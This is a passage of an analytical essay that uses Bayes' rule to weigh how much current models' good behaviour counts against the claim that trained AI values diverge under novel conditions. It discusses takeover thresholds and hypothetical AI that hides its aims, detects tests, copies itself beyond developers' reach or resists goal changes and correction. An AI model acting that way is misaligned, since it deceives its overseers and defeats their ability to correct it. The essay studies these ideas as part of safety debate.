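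## How much good behaviour in current models should count

Good behaviour can't refute the claim that trained values fail under enough novelty, but it can make the claim less probable. Probability theory can be used to work out how much less, and the result depends heavily on how likely it is that present conditions are novel enough to test the claim, a probability that neither side usually states.

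### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. It tells a person how to change a degree of belief after learning something. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the person gave H before seeing E. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability the person should give H after seeing E. *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* (Hartmann, 2024) defines evidence as confirming a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, disconfirming it if it lowers that probability, and irrelevant if it does neither. Evidence can therefore count against a theory even if no observation could contradict the theory outright.

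The rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

If the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds don't change. An observation supports a theory only if it was more likely under that theory than under its rivals.

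It also follows from the rule that

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The prior is an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each observation is. If seeing something would raise your confidence, then not seeing it must lower it. Yudkowsky named this principle "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay. His example was Earl Warren, who as attorney general of California in 1942 argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign. For that to be true, sabotage would have had to be evidence against a plot. Similarly, a pessimist who said that polite chatbots made a takeover more likely, because a cunning AI would be polite, would have to accept that rude chatbots made it less likely.

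### A worked example

Let c be the pessimists' core claim, that trained values diverge from intended ones under enough novelty. Let a be the auxiliary hypothesis that present conditions are novel enough. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to c and 0.3 to a, and treats them as independent. If both are true, AI systems should diverge seriously from what their developers intended, so the probability of seeing no serious divergence is 0.05. Otherwise it is 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative.

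| Case | Prior probability | Probability of good behaviour in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| c true, a true | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| c true, a false | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.378 |
| c false, a true | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| c false, a false | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.252 |

The products add up to 0.747, the overall probability of good behaviour. The two rows where c is true contribute 0.387 of this, so if the systems do behave well, the probability of c falls to 0.387 / 0.747, or about 0.52. The two rows where a is true contribute 0.117, so the probability of a falls to about 0.16. Good behaviour therefore lowers the probability of a by nearly half, and that of c by much less.

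If the systems diverge instead, which had a probability of 0.253, c rises to 0.213 / 0.253, or about 0.84, and a rises to about 0.72. The average of the two results for c, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.6, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

So good behaviour lowers c by about 0.08, and divergence would raise it by about 0.24. Updates can legitimately differ in size when one observation was much more likely than the other. Here good behaviour was about three times as likely as divergence, so it should move c about a third as far. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of counting the evidence one-sidedly, but unequal updates alone don't show this.

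How far c moves depends on a. With the other numbers unchanged, good behaviour multiplies the odds on c by 1 − 0.94 × P(a), and divergence multiplies them by 1 + 8.5 × P(a). Starting with c at 0.6, this gives:

| Probability of a | c after good behaviour | c after divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.92 |

Two people can start with the same value of c, agree on what they would expect to see in each case, and still end up at 0.52 and 0.27 after watching the same chatbots. Neither has reasoned badly; they differ because one thought the chatbots were probably facing a real test and the other didn't, so they should be arguing about a.

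A pessimist who says that today's conditions are no test at all sets a to zero, as in the top row, so serious divergence today would not support c either. Soares commits himself to that row, at least for ordinary helpfulness, when he says that what we are seeing is "not evidence either way". But he and Yudkowsky also present a list of current misbehaviour as a sign of alien drives. They can consistently do both if a is small but above zero, as in the second row, but they then have to accept that good behaviour is very weak evidence against c, rather than none, while divergence is moderate evidence for it.

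They could also say that a varies by situation, being close to zero for a request to fix a spreadsheet and much higher for a laboratory test that threatens a model with replacement. That is reasonable, and it lets them learn from the laboratory test while ignoring the spreadsheet. But then a model that passes the laboratory test counts more against c than a model that fixes the spreadsheet.

A divergence can also carry more weight than good behaviour for a reason unrelated to novelty. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment in which people played prospectors choosing between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. In one version, the experimenters told them that a tycoon sometimes secretly put gold in the mine. Rocks were then better evidence about the mine, because gold might have come from the tycoon. In another version, a bandit sometimes put in rocks. People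 learned more from rocks in the first version than in the second, as they should under Bayes' rule. AI developers are somewhat like the tycoon, since they reward friendly answers and patch unfriendly ones.

### A billion conversations and one new situation

In the example, repeating the same test soon stops helping. A second good result under the same conditions lowers the probability of c only from 0.518 to 0.513, and no number of further good results can take it below 0.512. The first result had already nearly eliminated the case in which c and a are both true. The main possibilities left are that c is true but these conditions are not novel enough, or that c is false, and both predict good behaviour equally well. Optimists often stress how many conversations have gone well, and a billion conversations of the same kind can show that conversations of that kind are safe. But lowering the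 probability of c further requires conditions that might be novel enough where the earlier ones were not.

Suppose conditions become more novel in ten stages, the last of which is the decisive regime. For simplicity, suppose also that if c is true, divergence is certain once some threshold stage is reached, and that if c is false, divergence never happens. A pessimist who gives c a probability of 0.6 and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be at any stage assigns 0.06 to each. Five stages of good behaviour rule out half of that 0.6, so the probability of c falls to 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. After nine stages, it is 0.06 / 0.46, or 0.13.

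Another pessimist puts 0.54 of the 0.6 on the last stage and spreads the remaining 0.06 over the first nine. After nine good stages this person is still at 0.57, which is legitimate because they expected good behaviour in those stages all along. But Bayes' rule forbids starting like the first pessimist and ending like the second, by moving the probability from each stage that passes without trouble onto later stages and none of it to the optimists' view. A pessimist may postpone the test, but each postponement should make them less pessimistic, and the change is small only for someone who had already put most of their probability on a late stage.

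Hindsight makes it hard for pessimists to know which kind they were. The figures 0.05 and 0.9 are supposed to be what a person would have said before seeing any chatbots. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, complains generally that such reconstructions ask people to imagine how strongly they would have expected a result they already know. A pessimist may sincerely remember expecting polite chatbots, while an optimist may sincerely remember that every pessimist expected the opposite.

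### Dividing the blame

Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science, argued in 1979 that Bayes' rule can settle whether a failed prediction should count against the core claim or the auxiliary hypothesis, a question that logic alone doesn't settle. His example was the moon, which seemed to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace appeared to have derived the effect from Newton's theory, but John Couch Adams then found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected figure no longer matched the observations. Although astronomers had treated the match as a triumph for Newton, they treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment and blamed the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing, such as tidal friction, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to affect the result.

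In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) repeats the calculation in a simpler form. He gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. He estimates that only about 2 percent of scientists' belief in rival theories went to rivals that would predict such an effect on their own. After the mismatch, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary hypothesis falls to 0.003. The abstract of the 1979 paper, on PhilArchive, says that a refutation may have "astonishingly little effect" on a scientist's confidence in the hard core of a theory.

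Dorling found that the high starting probability of Newton's theory mattered much less to its survival than he had first thought. If the priors are swapped, so that Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and the auxiliary to 0.067. The auxiliary still loses far more probability because almost none of the rivals to Newton's theory could explain the moon's motion either. He contrasts this with Marx's failed prediction about workers' living standards. Many rival theories had predicted that living standards would rise, so the failure had to make Marx's theory less probable.

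The evolutionary prediction resembles Marx's theory more than Newton's in this respect, because the optimists' view readily predicts good behaviour in current models. If optimists too had given good behaviour under truly novel conditions a probability of only 0.1, the probability of c in the example above would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.59. If they give it 0.9, the probability of c falls to 0.52, and it would fall further if a were more probable. A pessimist can't be as calm as the astronomers were without first showing that present conditions are probably not novel enough.

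The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a general formula in 2001. It assumes that a result affects the core claim only by showing that the core claim and the auxiliary are not both true. In the form that Gershman gives, and with the letters used here,

new P(c) = P(c) × (1 − P(a | c)) / (1 − P(a | c) × P(c))

where P(a | c) is the probability of a if c is true. With c at 0.6 and a at 0.3, this gives 0.512, the same floor that repeated good behaviour approaches in the example. A pessimist who starts at 0.95 falls only to 0.93. That looks like stubbornness, but the odds on c have shrunk by the same factor, 0.7, in both cases. Dorling warns of this illusion: if the probability that a theory is false triples from 0.05 to 0.15, the theory still seems to be in good health.

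Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005 that his simplifying assumption is far stronger than it looks. It effectively requires good behaviour to be just as likely if c is true and a is false as if c is false. Some pessimists wouldn't accept that. Soares's remark about early humans gorging on honeycomb suggests that a hidden mismatch should sometimes show slightly in behaviour even in fairly familiar conditions. If it shows often enough to lower the probability of good behaviour from 0.9 to 0.7 when c is true and a is false, then good behaviour lowers the probability of c to 0.46 instead of 0.52, and divergence raises it to 0.88 instead of 0.84. Pessimists who expect early warning signs should therefore change their confidence in c more in response to current models' behaviour, whether it is good or bad.

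### Where the numbers come from

Mayo thinks that this merely restates the problem. She points out that a scientist who swapped Dorling's degrees of belief about the theory and the auxiliary would blame the theory. The scientist would have to swap everything, including how well each hypothesis explains the result, since Dorling showed that swapping the priors alone is not enough. But Mayo's main objection still holds, because the calculation shows what follows from certain degrees of belief and can't show that anyone ought to hold them. Hartmann, who defends Bayesian methods, doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution either.

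Mayo would rather ask whether anyone has tested the auxiliary hypothesis severely. She distinguishes having reason to think it is false from merely lacking reason to think it is true. In the moon case, she argues, the mismatch alone left astronomers unable to blame Newton's theory, but it didn't justify near certainty that the auxiliary was false.

This applies to the novelty reply. If nobody has shown that present conditions are novel enough, good behaviour is only weak evidence against the core claim, but it doesn't show that present conditions aren't novel enough either. In the worked example, good behaviour lowers the probability of a from 0.3 to 0.16, and almost all of that drop comes from cases where c is true. If c is false, good behaviour is no evidence about a. A pessimist who infers from a model's good behaviour that the test was too easy has assumed c.

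Researchers can sometimes check an auxiliary hypothesis separately. Gershman recounts a 1920s dispute between Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson, who ran similar experiments on whether atoms gave off charged particles under bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's didn't. James Chadwick resolved the dispute by testing the assistants. He found that Pettersson's reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could have been coming out. Researchers could run a similar check on AI by deliberately giving a model a wrong motive and seeing whether ordinary use exposes it. If it does, ordinary use is a better test of a model's motives than pessimists think.

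Gershman uses "ad hoc" only as a label for an auxiliary hypothesis that had a low prior but makes the awkward result very likely. By that standard, someone who all along gave a 0.7 chance to "present conditions are not novel enough" isn't making an ad hoc excuse, while someone who gave it 0.05 until the first good chatbot appeared is. Gershman concludes more broadly that a perfectly rational person can resist a great deal of contrary evidence, but he adds that the same habits of mind can lead to preposterous beliefs. Showing that a pessimist resisted the evidence rationally therefore doesn't tell us whether the pessimist is right.

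### Did pessimists learn anything from events?

In the 2024 discussion where Barnett complained about unfalsifiable theories, AI safety researcher Alex Turner used conservation of expected evidence against MIRI, where people seemed to have grown more confident of disaster over the years. Turner argued that to become more confident, they must have observed something that was more likely if they were right. The world could then have turned out in a way that lowered their confidence, so their theory was falsifiable the whole time. In Turner's experience, people sympathetic to MIRI deny this. Turner added that if a hypothesis makes no predictions about the present, nobody can validly use the success of language models to change its probability.

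One person replied that people can learn without observing anything. For example, a mathematician may work out a theorem today that they didn't know yesterday. Bayes' rule in its usual form doesn't account for this, because it assumes people already know everything that follows from their beliefs. So a pessimist may have become more confident purely by thinking harder.

Another participant did name some observations, saying that other people's plans for making AI safe kept turning out to have visible flaws and that the planners didn't seem to learn from them. The participant therefore predicted, among other things, that the field would go on lacking a clear theory of how to align AI. Hartmann analyses a similar argument in physics, where some people take the failure to find any alternative to string theory as evidence for it. He shows that such a failure can count as evidence, provided that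 people are unsure how many alternatives exist and would be less likely to find none if there were many. Similarly, a long and serious search that finds no method of alignment is some evidence that methods are scarce.

Turner's argument therefore works against anyone who says both that events made them more confident and that no event could have made them less confident. It doesn't show that those events were chatbots behaving well or badly. But a pessimist who became more confident because alignment plans kept failing has to become less confident if a plan succeeds, and it would be useful to know in advance what they would accept as success.

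### Theories that agree about the near future

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, objected in the same discussion to calling any theory unfalsifiable. He holds that calling X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y predict the same observations, in which case Y is equally unfalsifiable. In his view, someone who rejects X on that ground is misusing the word. They should say instead that they found X less plausible to begin with and don't expect to learn anything that would change this for a while. Kokotajlo thinks the charge makes more sense when applied to people, since some pundits carefully avoid predicting anything their opponents wouldn't. He thought MIRI was better than the average intellectual in this respect, though worse than some others who worry about AI.

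Martin Randall, another participant, answered that falsifiability is not symmetric. If one theory predicts that Jesus will return and another predicts that he won't, his return tomorrow would refute the second, but a day without his return would refute neither. Kokotajlo replied that such a day does count slightly against the first theory if the theory assigned some probability to a return that day, and that enough such days would nearly refute it. Randall thought they were arguing about a definition. He preferred to reserve "falsifiable" for theories that some possible observation would contradict, and to call two theories with the same predictions indistinguishable.

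Randall's usage is the standard one, but Kokotajlo's is more useful for deciding how much good behaviour should count, because a likelihood ratio always compares two theories. Kokotajlo's reply about uneventful days also limits what the novelty reply can achieve, because a year without trouble counts against the pessimist if the pessimist gave trouble that year a higher probability than the optimist did.

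The comparison also gives credit for some predictions that could never have failed. Randall picked out several from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007, including that an AI could be charismatic. A chatbot with no charisma would not have contradicted that prediction. Still, Randall thought these predictions had aged very well, and people who expected AI to become that capable deserve some credit over those who didn't. But the credit is for a view about what AI can do, which many optimists share, and that view doesn't bear on what goals AI will have.

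In another exchange, a pessimist told Turner that they expected AI to look great until it exploded, so both of their theories made the same short-term predictions and should earn the same credit. Turner objected that if "anything can happen before the explosion", the theory should lose credit to one that predicts the present sharply. The pessimist's defence works only if they positively expected things to go well for now, rather than merely declining to rule it out. Suppose that optimists gave good behaviour a probability of 0.9, and that the pessimist's confidence in their own theory starts at 0.6. If the pessimist also gave good behaviour 0.9, seeing it leaves their confidence at 0.6. If they had no idea what to expect and gave it 0.5, their confidence drops to 0.45.

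A third participant defended the pessimists by pointing out that successfully predicting chess moves with a theory of chess is no evidence against someone else's theory of Go. Similarly, the participant argued, worries about AI concern what happens after it becomes generally more capable than people, so critics should attack the arguments themselves rather than appeal to today's models. Turner answered that the arguments use assumptions that also apply to today's models. For example, if specifying what people want is laborious and error-prone, it should have been hard to get GPT-4 to help people. A pessimist may reply that specifying wants was never the difficulty, but then the assumption that it is hard can't support the conclusion about later systems.

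On Hartmann's account of indirect evidence, an experiment on one system can be evidence about another if some further fact affects both. For example, physicists can't experiment on a black hole, but some study a cloud of ultracold atoms that obeys similar equations, hoping to learn about black holes from it. Likewise, even if no current model can show what it would do with power, today's models can be evidence about an AI in the decisive regime if, for instance, gradient descent forms motives in the same way in both. But getting this evidence requires studying how the motives form, and we learn little about that by counting polite replies.

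One critic asked pessimists whether they would change their minds if training on human ratings kept working until AI was as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, and then well beyond. The critic thought a person could stay unmoved only if they believed that it doesn't matter when the method breaks down, or had known in advance when it would. The reply was that things had so far gone almost exactly as expected. The pessimist who put 0.54 on the last stage holds this position, and it is consistent with the rules of probability. But the critic was right that such a person should be able to say now, at least roughly, which stages they expect to go well.

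### What high confidence rests on

If present evidence is very weak, it barely changes people's views. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.05 to a, and who starts with a probability of 0.5 for c, would rise only to 0.59 on c after a serious divergence. A probability of 0.95 for c requires odds of 19 to 1. A pessimist who discounts nearly all current behaviour has to get almost all of the support for those odds from the prior argument, meaning whatever made c plausible before anyone observed a chatbot.

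A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book argued that lack of proof is no reason to disbelieve a claim, unless the claim implied that there would be proof by now. On this view, someone who doubts that AI will be disastrous should say that their prior is low. This is correct, but by the same reasoning, a pessimist can't treat the lack of counterevidence as support. The defender also thought that any non-expert who comes away from this one short book as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake.

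Uncertainty about an argument also limits how confident anyone can be in its conclusion. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the prior argument is sound, and would put c at 0.95 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.76. To get near 0.95, the pessimist must either be almost sure of the argument or have other arguments that would still hold if it failed. If those other arguments kept c at 0.8 without the first one, the overall probability would be about 0.91. One participant in the 2024 discussion reported that Soares claims to have a case for expecting disaster that doesn't depend on a single argument, with several separate routes leading to it.

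Good behaviour in current models can't by itself make optimists very confident either. An optimist who wants to go from 0.6 to 0.27 because today's chatbots behave well needs *a* to be around 0.8. The good behaviour can't justify that figure, because it lowers *a*, so the optimist has to argue separately that the conditions these systems already face are novel in the way that matters.

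## Where "novel enough" begins

An AI system can face a new input, such as a question nobody has asked it before, or a new option, such as a chance to steal money without anyone noticing. The optimists' evidence is mostly about new inputs, while pessimists mostly worry about new options. A bank clerk who has answered a thousand unfamiliar questions honestly hasn't shown what they would do with the keys to the vault. New tools do give an AI new options, but far smaller ones than control of a country.

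Pessimists sometimes rely on new inputs too. Yudkowsky and Soares note that current models act strangely when users give them bizarre text designed to break their safety training, and suggest that this indicates how a smarter AI would act in a different environment. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody will be choosing a superintelligence's inputs to trip it up. But pessimists who cite bad behaviour under strange inputs must also accept good behaviour under such inputs as some evidence against their view.

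### Four possible boundaries

Pessimists have named at least four changes that could make conditions novel enough. An AI might gain a real opportunity to take control, become more intelligent than people, become able to invent powerful technology, or become able to build its own successors. The novelty reply is testable only if people can recognise the relevant change when it happens, and preferably beforehand.

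Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the option of taking control. In a passage of their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, they distinguish a time before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, from a time after, when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Neither period covers an AI that can resist changes to its goals but can't kill everyone. An AI might reach that stage long before it could kill everyone, by copying itself to computers its developers can't reach.

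This boundary depends partly on how well people defend themselves, so nobody can locate it by examining a model alone. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, also thinks "taking over" is poorly defined. Taking over the United States would presumably count. Taking over North Korea might count too, since other countries already leave its hostile government alone rather than risk a nuclear war. Even running a company and gradually expanding it might be enough.

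The AI's beliefs also matter, because it would act on its own estimate of its chances of taking over. One participant in a discussion of Barak's views imagined an AI whose estimate rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try to take over when the estimate reaches 23 percent. Its developers would see no attempt for 22 days. If they could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18 percent, and they would probably catch it and could study it. But they wouldn't know the threshold in advance, or even whether the AI made decisions this way.

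The boundary of superhuman intelligence is easier to measure, because people can compare AI with humans one skill at a time. MIRI's statement of its case, *The Problem*, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. But as Barak points out, different skills pass the human level at different times, so an AI meets MIRI's definition only when even its weakest skill is substantially better than a human's. It might be able to take control well before then if it didn't need the skills it still lacked.

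The book also mentions an AI that escapes onto the internet and invents new kinds of biotechnology. Developers could test a model's inventive ability with unsolved engineering problems, unless the model hid what it could do. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a model could hide this for long. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. He expected people to see earlier systems do something slightly less impressive before an AI could build molecular machines.

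The ability to build successors is probably the easiest of the four to anticipate, because a company can measure how much of its research its AI systems do without help. In 2025 OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities included a threshold for fully automated AI research, at which the company planned to halt development until it had specified safeguards. Christiano doesn't consider self-improvement a crucial threshold, since he expects AI systems to get better at research gradually. Barak would set the threshold at a model that can train a more intelligent successor entirely by itself, without using more computation than its own training took. Even then, if one model took eight months to train and each later one took half as long as the last, the whole series would still take 16 months.

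So people could watch for automated research and, to a lesser extent, inventions, but the option of taking control is much harder to recognise. Unfortunately, the pessimists' main argument for postponing the test is about taking control.

### The argument from before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares give this argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website. It goes roughly like this:

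1. Developers can safely experiment only on AI systems that couldn't kill everyone if an experiment went wrong.
2. Such a system has no realistic option of taking control and, if it reasons correctly, knows this. A later system will have the option and know that too.
3. The two systems therefore face different choices, so the first one's good behaviour is weak evidence about the second.
4. Developers could try to make a weak system believe that it has the option. But to know whether this puts it in the same state of mind as a real opportunity would, they need a theory of how it thinks.
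5. They also need a theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent or create successors, because they will be applying lessons from one mind to a different one.
6. Nobody can test these theories under the real conditions until an AI has a real opportunity to take control. If the theories turn out to be wrong at that point, nobody survives to correct them.

Their example is a plan to make your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching, and they can beat him up or deny him the real job. A real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is very different from bullying people who can still stop him. If Bob behaves well in the town, you have learned how he behaves when he would lose the job by misbehaving.

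Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an essay about projects that allow only one try. He writes that you can't find out whether someone will be honest with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. He also imagines philosophers in a Greek city who choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. Like Bob, the boy knows they are watching, but he will also have a different brain by the time he rules. This change illustrates the fifth step, which the example of Bob leaves out.

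Tests can also miss problems when no mind is involved. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could have fully reproduced those months in a vacuum chamber on Earth. Yudkowsky points out that NASA understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands what goes on inside an AI.

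The forecaster Kokotajlo added in the discussion of the essay that rockets don't try to work out whether they are being tested. An AI that can recognise tests is similar to a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 when astronauts are aboard. If many other parts of the program depended on that variable and nobody could read the code, no series of test flights would be very reassuring.

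### Is this a separate reason for postponement?

The argument doesn't rely on evolution, and its first three steps don't assume that AI will have bad values. They apply to Bob even if he is a saint, because his record as mock dictator would look the same if he were merely patient. The argument is therefore a separate reason to think that present conditions are a weak test.

But the argument gives no reason to think that trained values will diverge from intended ones. One defender of the argument said that conditions differ before and after an AI becomes able to take over, because it then has an incentive to defect, while a weaker AI mostly doesn't. That is true only of an AI that wants something people would refuse to give it. An AI that wanted what its developers intended would also become able to take over, but wouldn't do it. So the argument shows that if values have diverged, tests on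 weak systems may fail to reveal it. Using the argument to show that values have diverged, or probably will, restates the core claim.

A critic of Yudkowsky noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A difference between two environments doesn't establish that something will fail in the second, because the difference may not matter. A defender replied that several things will change when AI becomes able to take control, and that a single relevant change would probably be fatal. They disagree about how many of the differences matter and how much, and the before-and-after argument alone doesn't settle that.

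The argument can also become circular when applied to a particular case. Suppose a model finds a password that would let it take over its company's computers, and doesn't use it. A pessimist may say that the model suspected a trap, or thought it would probably fail. Either could be true, but the good behaviour can't itself be the evidence for it. Pessimists need evidence beyond the model's behaviour of what it believed, such as evidence from tools that read its internal activity.

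### A chain of gradually stronger models

Barak's main complaint in his autumn 2025 review was that the book treats a continuous process as a sharp divide. He replaces the single Bob with many generations of Bobs, each somewhat more capable than the last. They start with short coding tasks, then do the work of an intern, a junior employee and a senior one, and later manage teams of other Bobs. One may become the real mayor of a town, and a later one may govern a province. In the pessimists' story, every Bob seems perfectly helpful until people make the Bobs dictators of the world. To do this, Bobs that are imperfect at everything else would have to hide their intentions perfectly.

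Barak thinks that AI may become less safe over time, and that companies may explain away the warning signs. But in that case he expects people to see a series of failures, with the harm rising roughly exponentially, well before an AI could kill everyone, so humanity would have had many chances to prevent that outcome and missed them all.

He also describes what a disaster without warning would require. Some model would have to develop hidden aims, care only about taking over the world, identify with future models, and wait for a much later model to act. If it already ran a sizeable company, it would have to keep pretending instead of using the company for its own ends. Many copies would be running at once, including copies of rival companies' models, and if even a few misjudged when to act, people might catch them.

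A rough calculation shows why the number of copies matters. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent occasions on which it might give itself away. If the chance of slipping is 1 percent each time, the chance that it never slips is about 1 in 23,000. If the chance of slipping is 0.01 percent each time, the chance that it never slips is about 90 percent. Barak's argument therefore depends on aims being hard to hide. Pessimists answer that a model waiting to act on its aims doesn't have much to hide, since it only has to do its job in the meantime.

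One participant in the discussion also argued that an AI capable of moderate harm would avoid causing it, because people would shut it down. Another, who had written a paper with Barak about models that pursue hidden goals, expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, which would look like progress, because companies would have commercial reasons to train away visible misbehaviour without removing its cause. Kokotajlo agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would be too fast for people to see several failed takeovers before one succeeded.

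If alignment is failing, Barak expects to see increasing harm, while his critics expect to see less and less misbehaviour until it is too late. Increasing harm would count against the critics' account of how disaster arrives, but not against their belief that it will. A long period with little harm or misbehaviour would reassure Barak much more than it would reassure his critics.

Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through this middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, which will give people time to find and correct problems. An AI like Microsoft would fall into the gap in the book's definition, because it could resist changes to its goals but could not kill everyone.

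But Microsoft pursues its interests fairly openly because people tolerate a company that wants profits. An AI whose aims nobody would tolerate has more reason to hide them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to enslaved dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

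In his version, Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable methods of building AI that would require a leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. An alignment method that works on one model, Mₙ, then only has to work on the next, Mₙ₊₁, which is similar.

Small steps help only if each one makes the next one safer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a bomb that might set fire to the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, is no protection if nothing unusual happens below the dangerous size. The smaller tests would be useful if physicists could use them to measure something that predicts the effect of the full bomb, such as how fast the heat escapes. Barak and Christiano think research on successive models will provide such measurements, and the pessimists mostly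 doubt it.

Several small risks can also add up to a large one. Kokotajlo expects more than one dangerous step, because each generation of AI will help build the next and any generation could go wrong. If there were only two steps, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the overall chance would be 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. Dividing the transition into more steps lowers the total risk only if the risk at each step falls fast enough.

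### The first critical try

In 2022, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first one where failure would be irreversible. But he rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thought researchers could learn a lot from trial and error, and could even study in advance how an AI might deceive its developers by looking more aligned than it is. He also wrote in the same post that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. His main worry was that nothing would force companies to solve the problem before they went ahead.

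Yudkowsky denies having meant that people can learn nothing. Commenters on *Irretrievability* quote a passage from his 2022 list of dangers in which he grants that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems. One of his defenders said that the question was always whether people would learn enough, and compared it to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to pay this month's rent, which can't be answered just by saying that selling pictures brings in money.

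This clears up part of the dispute, since a pessimist who accepts that weak systems can teach people something about alignment can call the evidence from them weak but not worthless. Sam Marks, one of the researchers whom Yudkowsky's defenders accused of misreading him, replied that the disagreement is about how much work with weaker AI helps. Marks thinks it can substantially change the chance of catastrophe at each new level of ability, and that Yudkowsky has never explained well why it would help so little.

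Yudkowsky answers the argument from gradual change by saying that some attempt still has to come last. His example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 to keep Germany out. The French left gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest, which they thought would hold up an invading army for at least three days, and more probably a week. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes. The invasion was gradual, since battalions crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't learn from the first and rebuild the line before the others arrived.

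He is equally doubtful about plans to find and patch faults after release. Engineers on Earth could correct mistakes in the Viking 1 Mars lander by sending it new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery that accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. An AI that resisted correction would be a similar problem, since the fault would be in the part that people needed in order to fix it.

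These examples show that a project can be gradual, draw on a lot of experience and still allow only one real attempt, but not that the attempt will probably fail. As one commenter noted, Germany also had only one try at getting around the Maginot Line, and succeeded.

Another critic asked what counts as a first try. If deflecting a small asteroid is practice for deflecting a large one, then perhaps humanity's first try at surviving AI was GPT-2, in 2019. Kokotajlo answered that being first is a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is close to a true first try, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the same space station is not, even though the astronauts are new.

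Kokotajlo then lists differences that would make an AI's critical moment more like a first try. Its developers may have changed its design or training. It may be able to tell the real situation from a test. It may also change its mind about its goals after long discussions with thousands of copies of itself. This list is more useful than a single threshold for "novel enough" because developers can check some of the differences beforehand. They know what they changed in training, and they can measure how often a model recognises tests. They can also run more realistic tests, which would make the moment less of a first try, or add independent safeguards, which would make it less critical.

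### Fixed and moving boundaries

Suppose a company releases five models, each more capable than the last, and all behave well. One pessimist sets a fixed boundary before the first release, at the point where an AI can do all the research needed to train its successor. Another pessimist decides after each release whether that model was a real test.

| Model | What it can do | Fixed boundary | Moving boundary |
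|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | Answer questions | Not a test | Not a test; wait for M₂ |
| M₂ | Work alone for a day | Not a test | Not a test; wait for M₃ |
| M₃ | Manage a team of other AI systems | Not a test | Not a test; wait for M₄ |
| M₄ | Do all the research needed to train M₅ | A test, and M₄ passed | Not a test; wait for M₅ |
| M₅ | Copy itself beyond its developers' reach | A harder test, and M₅ passed | Not a test; wait for M₆ |

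The two pessimists agree about every model up to M₃, and a critic who heard only those verdicts might accuse both of making excuses. At M₄, the first pessimist has to become less confident, but the second doesn't. Until then, the critic can tell them apart only by checking what each wrote before M₁.

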